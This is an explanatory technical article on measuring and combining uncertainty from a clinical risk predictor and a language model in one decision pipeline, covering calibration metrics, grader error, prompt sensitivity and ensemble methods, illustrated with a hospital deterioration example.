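# Estimating and combining uncertainty from machine-learning predictions and language-model answers in one decision pipeline

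## The pipeline, its two components and what uncertainty means for each

Many automated decisions now use two kinds of model together. A predictor learns from labelled cases and outputs a class, a probability or some other number. A large language model takes a written prompt and returns free text. Organisations combine the two because their records include both tables and prose, and a decision may depend on either. Both models make mistakes, so whoever runs the pipeline needs a measure of how far to trust each output and a way to combine the two measures in one decision.

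One example is a hospital service that decides whether a patient needs urgent review for clinical deterioration, an acute worsening that raises the short-term risk of death or serious harm. Its predictor uses laboratory values and vital signs, and its language model processes the clinical notes. According to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, deterioration affects up to 5% of hospitalised patients, and early-warning models often use only structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. A nurse's remark that the patient seems confused may appear only in the notes. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) defines deterioration as any of three events within 24 hours: death in intensive care, the start of drugs that raise blood pressure, or mechanical ventilation. Anyone can check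 this definition against the record afterwards. The hospital in this example adopts an equally strict definition, called "deterioration within 24 hours".

### What each component outputs

The predictor estimates P(Y = 1 | x), the probability that the event Y happens given the inputs x. A threshold then turns this estimate into a yes or a no. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) built such a predictor from the records of 30,021 heart failure patients, 22% of whom died within a year. Its score runs from 0 to 1, and a hospital might treat everyone above 0.7 as high risk. A fixed predictor normally gives the same number for the same inputs.

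A language model works in small steps. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, write out in general form:

p(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

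The software may pick each token by a random draw, so two calls with the same prompt can return different wording or a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. This makes the output repeatable, but a repeated answer can still be uncertain. If "yes" has probability 0.51 and "no" has 0.49, a model at temperature zero returns "yes" every time.

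### Four ways to connect them

The predictor's output can go into the language model's prompt. In the hospital, the prompt would contain the notes and the predicted risk of deterioration, and the language model would write the assessment. Yu and colleagues do this with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Their prompts can include the risk score, the decision threshold and a summary of how well the predictor performs near that score. The summary matters because a score of 0.4 alone does not show how often patients with that score go on to die.

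The language model can also come first and extract a feature for the predictor. The hospital might ask it whether the notes record new confusion, then add the answer to the predictor's inputs. In *Paging Dr. GPT*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the discharge summaries of 14,011 heart patients and asked it to rate each patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health from 1 to 100. They fed the ratings to a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that outputs a probability. Because the predictor comes last, the final probability still comes from a model fitted to real outcomes.

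In a parallel arrangement, both components judge the same outcome separately. The hospital's predictor estimates a risk from the measurements, the language model estimates one from the notes, and a rule merges them. Pabalan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, tried this on a scale that anaesthetists use to grade how ill a patient is before surgery. A predictor graded patients from structured data, GPT-4o graded them from notes, and a weighted average combined the two grades. They argue for keeping the components apart because a language model that receives an earlier prediction may follow it, an effect called anchoring.

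In the last arrangement, a hand-over, one component takes the case when the other is unsure. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, attached a language model to COMPOSER, a predictor of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). A COMPOSER score above 0.75 triggers an alert at once. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, with three calls per sign and a majority vote, and a calculator ranks the possible diagnoses. The share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the system caught nearly the same share of sepsis cases. However, the scoring rule made this result look better than it was. Sepsis anywhere in the top five diagnoses could trigger an alert, but for a patient without sepsis, the study counted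 a false alarm only when sepsis ranked first.

Our hospital could copy the scheme by letting the predictor decide the clear cases and sending the middle band to the language model. Real systems also mix the arrangements. In another design that Pabalan and colleagues tested, the predictor decided every case where its confidence was at least 95%, and the rest went to GPT-4o with the prediction included in the prompt. They did not formally calibrate the predictor's probabilities first, so its stated confidence may not have matched how often it was right.

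### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to this distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. For example, two patients can have identical charts, but only one deteriorates. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or information could reduce it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats and would improve with more pictures of them.

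Both kinds of uncertainty arise for the language model too. A note reading "not himself today" is ambiguous however good the model is, whereas failing to recognise an abbreviation is a gap in the model's knowledge. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that the two call for different responses. The model has reason to ask for clarification when a note is ambiguous, and to look something up or defer to someone else when it lacks knowledge.

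*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. Suppose nobody has measured a patient's blood lactate. For a predictor with no lactate column, the resulting uncertainty is irreducible noise, but a doctor can reduce it by ordering the test.

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ it is

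H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and with the logarithm in base 2 the unit is the bit. A fifty-fifty forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 forecast has 0.47, and a certain one has 0.

Entropy can also separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when several models are available. Suppose two predictors, trained on different samples of patients, give the same person risks of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits measures their disagreement, which is the epistemic part. If both predictors had given 0.5, the average would still have an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. Lin and colleagues give the general formula, in which total entropy equals the average entropy of the individual models plus a term for their disagreement.

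The formula breaks down for a language model because a deployed model is a single set of weights, with no second version whose predictions could differ from its own. Applied to one model, the formula sets the epistemic part to zero and counts all the uncertainty as noise, including what comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Methods for language models therefore have to approximate the split in other ways.

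### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A confidence is a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that a particular output is correct. An uncertainty score is any number that rises as an output becomes less reliable, and it need not be a probability. Entropy, for example, is an uncertainty score, so 0.47 bits cannot be read as a 47% probability. Usage varies between authors (Valdenegro-Toro lets a "confidence" exceed 1), so it is worth checking which kind of number a method returns before multiplying it by anything.

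A confidence is calibrated if it agrees with observed frequency. Lin and colleagues write this as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the confidence c takes, where Y = 1 means the output is correct. Of all outputs with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The same applies to forecasts of events. If the hospital's predictor gives a risk of 0.3 to a thousand patients, about three hundred should deteriorate.

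Calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. If 5% of the hospital's patients deteriorate, a predictor that outputs 0.05 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help staff decide whom to see first. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates scores above a randomly chosen patient who does not. The constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

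A predictor can also rank patients well but give the wrong probabilities. If every risk from a good predictor were halved, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would stay the same, but every probability would be too low. The halved risks would still be adequate for a ward that only wants a list of its ten sickest patients, but not for a pipeline that combines them with another probability.

Odds are often more convenient than probabilities for combining evidence. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a 5% risk is odds of 1:19. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its frequency among patients who have the event divided by its frequency among those who do not. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose notes mention new confusion for 40% of patients who deteriorate and 10% of those who do not. The ratio is 4, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a risk of 4/23,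 or about 17%. Deterioration can remain fairly unlikely even after an alarming finding if it was rare to begin with.

Shashikumar and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to rank diagnoses, multiplying the probabilities of many signs given each disease. The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent once the disease is known. Fever and a fast heartbeat tend to occur together, so treating them as independent counts some of the evidence twice.

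### An event probability is not an answer confidence

The predictor estimates the probability of an event in the world, such as this patient deteriorating within 24 hours. A language model's confidence is usually about its own text. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) defines it as the probability that the model's answer to a question is correct. *Shared Doubt* (2026) uses a typical confidence prompt, with the instruction to "estimate the probability the answer is correct" on a scale from 0 to 100.

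In a classifier, the probability of an event and the confidence in the predicted class are so closely related that people rarely distinguish them. If a predictor gives a 10% risk of deterioration and the pipeline records "will not deteriorate", the confidence in that class is 90%, and either number can be calculated from the other. With free text, the relationship depends on what the answer was about. Four outputs that all carry the number 0.90 illustrate this.

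| Output | What the 0.90 refers to | Implied probability of deterioration, if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor: risk 0.90 | The event | 0.90 |
| Language model: "The patient will deteriorate within 24 hours" | Whether the answer is right | 0.90 |
| Language model: "The patient will not deteriorate within 24 hours" | Whether the answer is right | 0.10 |
| Language model: "The notes record new confusion" | Whether the reading of the notes is right | Unknown without further data |

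A program that averages the first and third rows gets 0.90, even though the two components contradict each other. The fourth row is harder to fix, because converting its confidence into a risk requires measuring how often confused patients deteriorate. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, call what a signal is about its "object of concern", and warn that this can change as the signal moves through a system, even when the signal itself stays the same.

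Judging whether an answer is correct also requires a reference to compare it with. The record shows whether a patient deteriorated within 24 hours, but whether a patient *needs urgent review* is a judgement on which clinicians differ. On the pre-surgery scale that Pabalan and colleagues studied, two anaesthetists choose the same grade for the same patient only 40% to 60% of the time. On such a question, a language model's calibrated confidence of 0.6 would be the probability that its answer agrees with whoever supplied the label.

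The probability that a language model generates an answer can differ from the probability of the event it describes. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that aims to be right as often as possible should always answer "heads", so its probability of generating that word should approach 1 while the probability of the event stays at 0.6. They argue that much of the overconfidence researchers report in language models is therefore a category error, because the two probabilities aren't meant to match. Their argument doesn't settle whether token probabilities can still rank answers usefully or whether a fitted correction can make them usable. They recommend asking the model to state the event probability in its answer, though they concede that these stated probabilities are often badly calibrated too.

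A language model's probabilities can be much too high even when the question is about the event itself. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave the same 18 measurements per patient to a trained predictor and to GPT-5.3 Instant, and asked the language model for a probability of death in hospital between 0 and 1. Of the 435 test patients, all with bleeding in the brain, 86 died. The language model ranked the patients by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87 depending on the prompt, against 0.91 for the predictor. But with the plainest prompt, it gave more than half the patients a risk of 0.5 or above, when only about a fifth died.

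The study did not formally test calibration, but its thresholds allow a rough check. Kuo and colleagues looked for the threshold that best balances missed deaths against false alarms. For a calibrated risk score, that threshold equals the base rate, here 0.20, because a score at the base rate has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The best threshold was 0.16 for the predictor and ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across four prompts for the language model.

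## How calibration is measured for predictions and for free-text answers

Comparing two models' best thresholds gives only a rough idea of their calibration. A proper check compares the stated probabilities with actual outcomes on labelled cases held out from training. This is mostly arithmetic for the predictor, but for free-text answers someone must first decide which ones were right. Grading mistakes can make well-calibrated confidence look poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

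### The standard measures on ten patients

Suppose the hospital's predictor scores ten patients, three of whom deteriorate. A real test would need far more patients, but using ten keeps the arithmetic short.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A reliability diagram plots the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the 0.8 group is well below the diagonal because only half of those patients deteriorated.

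The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group, or bin, weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |o_b − p_b|

For each bin b, n_b is the number of cases, o_b is the observed rate and p_b is the average predicted risk, while n is the total number of cases. For the ten patients, ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each patient's predicted risk and outcome, calculated without bins. The outcome is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise. The patients at 0.1 contribute 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, those at 0.4 contribute 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and those at 0.8 contribute 2 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.36. The total for the ten patients is 1.92, so the Brier score is 0.192.

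That number mixes several things together. Lin and colleagues describe a split, published by Murphy in 1973, that separates them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

- Reliability is the weighted mean of (p_b − o_b)², here 0.042. It is zero for a calibrated predictor.
- Resolution is the weighted mean of (o_b − o)², where o is the overall rate of 0.3. Here it is 0.060, and it grows as the groups' observed rates move apart.
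- The base-rate term is o(1 − o), here 0.21. It depends only on how common the event is.

A forecast of 0.3 for everyone would score 0.21. The predictor gained 0.060 on that by separating the patients and lost 0.042 by attaching the wrong numbers to the groups. (The split is exact here because everyone in a group has the same predicted risk. With mixed bins, small extra terms appear.)

The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the predictor assigned to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better. For the ten patients, the score is 0.55, compared with 0.61 for the constant forecast. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the predictor assigns a risk of exactly 0 to a patient who then deteriorates, the whole score becomes infinite.

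Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. ECE is not, since the constant forecast of 0.3 gets a perfect zero. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, found a milder case of this when they recalibrated language models' confidences. ECE often fell from above 0.4 to below 0.04, partly because the confidences had bunched together near the base rate. Wang and colleagues argue that high Brier scores expose the problem, but the Brier score also fell in their results, in one case from 0.420 to 0.215. The new confidences were better overall, even if they had become much less useful for distinguishing good outputs from bad.

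Ranking requires separate measures, such as the AUROC. Three of the ten patients deteriorated and seven did not, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs with one patient from each group. The patient who deteriorated has the higher predicted risk in 14 pairs and the same predicted risk in 5. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (14 + 2.5) / 21 = 0.79.

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes with the share of outputs the pipeline keeps, when it keeps the most confident ones and passes the rest to a person. "Risk" is the error rate among the kept outputs, and "coverage" is the share kept, which is the auto-decision rate. Suppose the hospital records "will deteriorate" for any predicted risk above 0.5 and "will not" otherwise. The four patients at 0.1 are then recorded as "will not" with confidence 0.9, those at 0.8 as "will deteriorate" with confidence 0.8, and those at 0.4 as "will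 not" with confidence 0.6. Keeping the four most confident outputs gives no errors, keeping eight gives an error rate of 25%, and keeping all ten gives 30%. The area under the curve is a common summary, and lower is better.

Like the AUROC, the curve stays the same when the confidences are rescaled without changing their order. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026), rescaling one model's confidences on trivia questions lowered ECE from 0.046 to 0.013 but left the area at 0.523. A hospital that wants fewer errors among its automatic decisions therefore needs a better score or a stricter cut-off.

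### Why ECE is hard to estimate

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If the hospital uses two bins split at 0.5, the same ten patients give an ECE of 0.14 instead of 0.18. The predicted risks of 0.1 were too high and those of 0.4 too low, and these errors partly cancel when they fall in the same bin. Binned ECE can even be zero for a miscalibrated model, as Chatterjee and Barber (2026) point out in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*.

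Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because with few patients in each bin, chance alone can make a well-calibrated predictor look miscalibrated. Suppose ten patients in a bin each have a true risk of deterioration of 0.5, and the predictor correctly gives 0.5. The probability that exactly five deteriorate is only about a quarter, and the average gap between the observed rate and 0.5 is 0.12. With a thousand patients in the bin, the average gap shrinks to about 0.013. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

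Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in expected calibration error (ECE) by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose true calibration error is zero. With 200 cases and 15 bins of equal width, the average ECE over a million runs was large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. It also affected which of three recalibration methods appeared best for ten image classifiers. Standard ECE led to the same choice as a more careful estimate for three of the classifiers, and the paper's less biased version of ECE did so for seven.

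Several repairs exist, each for a different part of the problem:

- Equal-mass bins hold the same number of cases each. With a 5% event rate, bins of equal width would put most of the hospital's patients in the lowest bin and leave a handful in the others. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins. Their own method also chooses the number of bins, taking as many as possible while the observed rate still rises from each bin to the next.
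- Debiased versions estimate how much of the ECE is chance and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the overestimate can differ between models, so the uncorrected figure is unsafe even for comparisons. The corrected figure can dip slightly below zero, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).
- Kernel versions drop the bins and estimate the observed rate at each risk from a weighted average of cases with similar risks. Someone still has to choose how similar is similar enough.

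A newer approach avoids both bins and kernels. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a recalibration function on some of the cases and measure how much it improves a suitable score on the rest. If the score does not improve, there is no sign of miscalibration. On average, the measured improvement is a lower bound on the true calibration error. In tests where the true error was known, this method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for yes-or-no outcomes.

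No estimator of calibration error is accurate in every case. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof of this for squared ECE, the average squared gap between predictions and true rates. For any estimator and any predictor whose outputs fill some interval around a value c, there is a possible pattern of outcomes that makes the estimator's average result wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. This bound is 0.125 for c = 0.5, and more data does not reduce it. In such patterns, the true rate jumps up and down between almost identical predictions, which is unlikely for most trained models.

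Their own estimator is easy to compute. It sorts the cases by predicted risk, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus prediction) by the next case's error, and averages the products. If the predictor is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average to zero. If its risks are all 0.2 too high, the products average about 0.04, which is the squared gap. On average, the estimator never overestimates squared ECE.

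The choice of bins matters less in some settings. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared recalibration methods for models that label every pixel of an image, and their ranking stayed the same from 20 bins to 50. A hospital with a few hundred labelled cases has far fewer predictions, so it should show the reliability diagram with the number of patients in each bin and report a debiased ECE alongside the Brier score.

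### Predictions that are numbers

A predictor can also forecast a quantity, such as a patient's blood lactate in six hours, and give an interval with it. A 90% interval should contain the measured value for about 90% of patients. The actual share of patients whose value falls within their interval is called coverage, which differs from the "coverage" in a risk-coverage curve.

Intervals can achieve high coverage just by being very wide. A range of 0 to 30 mmol/L would include nearly everyone's lactate, so average width has to be reported too. The interval score combines coverage and width by adding to the width a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the interval missed, where α is the allowed miss rate. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. An interval from 1.5 to 3.5 scores 2 if it contains the measurement. If the measurement is 4.0, the score is 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12.

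Predictors that output a whole distribution can be checked in more detail with the probability integral transform. For each patient, this is the probability that the forecast assigned to values at or below the measured one. For example, if the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5, a measurement of 2.5 is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 0.84. Over many patients, a calibrated predictor produces values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the values pile up at both ends, the forecasts are too narrow, and if they pile up in the middle, the forecasts are too wide. Values concentrated near 0 mean that the forecasts run too high, and values concentrated near 1 mean that they run too low. As with ECE, a predictor can pass this check without being useful, for example by giving every patient the same distribution taken from past records.

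When a language model gives a number and a confidence, measuring calibration requires a definition of "correct". Wang and colleagues counted a score as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, for example 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A wider tolerance counts more scores as correct, so the same confidences can look too high under a narrow tolerance and too low under a wide one.

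### What counts as a correct answer

Every free-text answer raises this problem. The simplest solution is exact match, which marks an answer correct only if its wording is the same as a reference answer's. This works if the hospital's prompt asks whether the notes record new confusion and allows only "yes", "no" or "not stated". It fails for open answers, because it would mark "newly disoriented" wrong if the reference answer were "new confusion".

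Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with the reference. An answer counts as right if its score passes a threshold, so it doesn't have to match the reference exactly. But "new confusion" and "no new confusion" share most of their words and have opposite meanings. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) compared seven automatic ways to judge correctness on 450 answers that four people had each labelled. Grading by another language model agreed best with the human labels, and most of the overlap scores did poorly.

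The choice of correctness check can change which uncertainty score appears to win. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) picked the check that most favored each score. One score, based on the least likely token in the answer, normally ranked in the top three on 12.5% of the datasets, but this rose to 50% with a favorable check. Published rankings of uncertainty scores therefore mean little without a description of how the answers were graded. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using tasks with an exact check where possible, such as writing code that can be run against tests.

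A long answer may be only partly right. If a summary of the notes makes four claims and three are true, neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes it accurately, and a single confidence of 0.7 does not show the doctor which sentence to check. Abbasli and colleagues used a language model to split each answer into claims of at most 15 words, then gave each claim its own confidence and label. ECE and the other measures apply to claims as they do to whole answers. This approach improved calibration on trivia questions but often worsened it on questions built around common misconceptions, because the models were confident in the false claims too.

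Claims from the same answer aren't independent. If the language model mixes up two admissions, most of the claims in its summary may be wrong, so 500 claims from 100 summaries carry less information than 500 separate cases.

### How grader errors distort accuracy and calibration

Language models now do much of this grading because people are slow and expensive. A grader's sensitivity s is the share of correct answers it marks correct, and its specificity t is the share of incorrect answers it marks incorrect.

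Let a be the true accuracy. Correct answers make up a share a of the total, and the grader passes s of them. Incorrect answers make up 1 − a, and the grader wrongly passes 1 − t of them. Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = s·a + (1 − t)(1 − a)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through an example with a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (t = 0.7). If the true accuracy is 0.6, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. This grader overstates accuracy when the true value is below 0.75 and understates it when the true value is above 0.75.

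The same happens in every bin of a reliability diagram. Suppose the hospital's language model is perfectly calibrated and its answers are split equally among four confidence levels.

| Confidence (equal to true accuracy) | Measured accuracy | Apparent problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | Confidence too low |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | Confidence too low |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | Confidence too high |

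The true ECE is zero, but the measured ECE is (0.22 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.08) / 4 = 0.10. A larger test set would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Recalibrating a model with incorrect labels can make its calibration worse. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, recalibrated predictors trained on US income data using labels with simulated errors. With one method, the true ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.092, but it fell to 0.008 when they corrected for the label errors first. They also tested image labels containing real human errors, where recalibrating without the correction again lowered the apparent ECE but raised the ECE against the reference labels.

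The correction reverses the formula:

a = (measured accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the example, (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 gives back 0.6. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is. Hanada and Futami apply it within each bin to get a corrected ECE.

To use this correction, the hospital has to know s and t, which usually means having people label some of the answers the grader has marked. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for their example grader and a measured accuracy of 0.3, about 200 human labels are needed to estimate the accuracy with an interval narrower than 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also magnifies errors when the grader is poor. If s + t − 1 is 0.1, an error of 0.03 in the measured accuracy becomes an error of 0.3.

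Sometimes it is better to estimate accuracy directly from human labels than to use a language-model grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on a direct estimate from the same human labels. On an easier benchmark, a grader did improve on it.

Taking a majority vote of several graders reduces errors but does not generally remove the bias. Three independent graders that are each wrong 30% of the time still produce a wrong majority 22% of the time. Language-model graders may also make the same mistakes, in which case voting helps less.

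The per-bin correction also assumes that s and t are the same at every level of confidence. This could easily fail in the hospital, because a fluent but wrong summary might get high confidence from one language model and a lenient mark from another. Labelling some answers by hand at both high and low confidence would show whether that happens.

### Answer length

Grader errors also affect AUROC. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if each label is flipped at random with probability p, and the answers are evenly split between right and wrong, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 drops to 0.74. The AUROC of every uncertainty score moves towards 0.5 by the same rule, so the order of the scores stays the same.

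The order is not preserved if the errors are related to the uncertainty score, and answer length is a common cause of this. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so they look more uncertain. Some overlap scores also give long answers lower scores, because extra words dilute the match with a short reference. Santilli and colleagues proved that this shared bias distorts the AUROC, and their tests confirmed it. Counting the tokens in an answer competed well with real uncertainty methods when overlap scores were the check, but came last when language models were the graders.

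The hospital can test for this by computing the AUROC of answer length alone. If length does nearly as well as the uncertainty score, the score may mostly be measuring length. Lin and colleagues note that dividing by the number of tokens reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Santilli and colleagues add that using the same language model to grade answers and estimate uncertainty could create another shared bias. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest computing the AUROC separately for several graders and averaging the results.

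### Confidence under rewording

Rewording a prompt can change a language model's confidence in an answer, even if its confidences are calibrated under both wordings. Suppose that with one wording, the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and 80% are correct. With another wording, the answers are the same, but half get a confidence of 0.7, of which 70% are correct, and half get 0.9, of which 90% are correct. Both sets of confidences are perfectly calibrated, but each answer's confidence differs by 0.1 between them. If the pipeline sends answers with a confidence below 0.85 to human review, switching to the second wording would move half of them from review to an automatic decision.

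In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence methods on 11 language models, using ten versions of the instructions and comparing only answers with the same meaning. For most methods, confidence changed little across the versions. On two sets of factual questions, the typical standard deviation in confidence was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method. This variation is small on average but can affect decisions about cases near a threshold.

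Seven of the ten methods had a bigger weakness. On both sets of questions, they gave nearly the same confidence to answers with different meanings, which should usually get different confidences. In the hospital, this would mean giving 0.9 to both "the notes record new confusion" and "the notes do not record new confusion". At most one can be true, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

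Calibration measures can fail to detect that a confidence score depends only on the question and not on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a method that uses the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer. It had a good ECE (0.01) and AUROC (0.83), even though it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Testing for this problem requires no correctness labels, only several answers to each question and a way to tell which ones mean the same.

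### Which measure to use

| Question | Predictor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Do the probabilities match what happens? | Reliability diagram and debiased ECE, using recorded outcomes | The same, using human labels or labels corrected for grader error |
| How good are the probabilities overall? | Brier score or log score | Brier score or log score on whether each answer is correct |
| Does the score rank cases well? | AUROC for patients who deteriorate against those who do not | AUROC for correct against incorrect answers, with answer length as a baseline |
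| How many errors remain if unsure cases go to a person? | Risk-coverage curve | Risk-coverage curve |
| Is a forecast number's stated uncertainty right? | Interval coverage and width, probability integral transform | Calibration of the confidence that the number is within a set tolerance |
| Which part of a long output can staff trust? | Does not apply | Confidence and ECE for separate claims |
| Does the confidence respond to meaning and ignore wording? | Does not apply | Spread across reworded prompts, and difference between conflicting answers |

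## Estimating the uncertainty of a learned predictor

Calibration measures test a probability or an interval, which a predictor can produce in several ways. Some methods need no computation beyond the prediction itself, while others require training ten models instead of one. The choice of method matters most for patients unlike those in the training data, because a predictor can be badly wrong about them and still output a risk close to 0 or 1.

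### The predictor's own probability

The simplest estimate is the predicted risk itself, which requires no extra computation. The predictor computes a score from the patient's measurements and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). In boosted trees, a common choice for tabular data, the score is the sum of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier trees.

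The predicted risk does not show how much data supports it. A risk of 0.1 could rest on ten thousand similar patients or on three. Beyond the range of the training data, the prediction depends mainly on the form of the model. Logistic regression extends its trend, so an extreme lactate can push the risk close to 1 even if no training patient had such a value. A decision tree whose last lactate split is at 8 mmol/L gives the same risk for lactates of 9 and 25. Temperature scaling and similar corrections improve the probabilities for familiar patients, but according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), they degrade when the data shift.

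The plain probability still works well for choosing which cases to leave to a person. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods by having each abstain from labelling the photographs where its uncertainty was highest. A single ordinary network was highly competitive and consistently did better than "evidential" networks, which output a distribution over probabilities in one run.

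### Training or sampling several models

An ensemble consists of several predictors trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights or on different samples of patients. Each member receives the same measurements and outputs a risk. The pipeline averages the risks and uses their spread as an uncertainty score. An ensemble of ten needs about ten times as much computation and storage as a single predictor. The spread also doesn't reflect errors that all members share, which can occur because they learned from the same records.

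BatchEnsemble needs fewer parameters than an ordinary ensemble because its members share one set of weights, which each member rescales with its own short lists of numbers. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary ensembles of ten neural networks. On US income data, it used 7,584 parameters, while the ordinary ensemble used 46,100. Across five tabular datasets, BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates were about as good as those of the ordinary ensembles.

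Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, gets many predictions from one neural network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Software normally disables it after training, but this method leaves it on, so fifty runs on the same patient give fifty slightly different risks. The output is again an average and a spread, and it takes one training and many runs to produce. Because the fifty variants share most of their weights, their predictions tend to differ too little, and the size of the spread depends on the dropout rate. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that researchers now generally rate the method below ensembles and Laplace methods on calibration.

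A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. The predicted risk is an average over all plausible weights θ, given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practical methods approximate it. Variational methods fit a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters and makes training compute-intensive.

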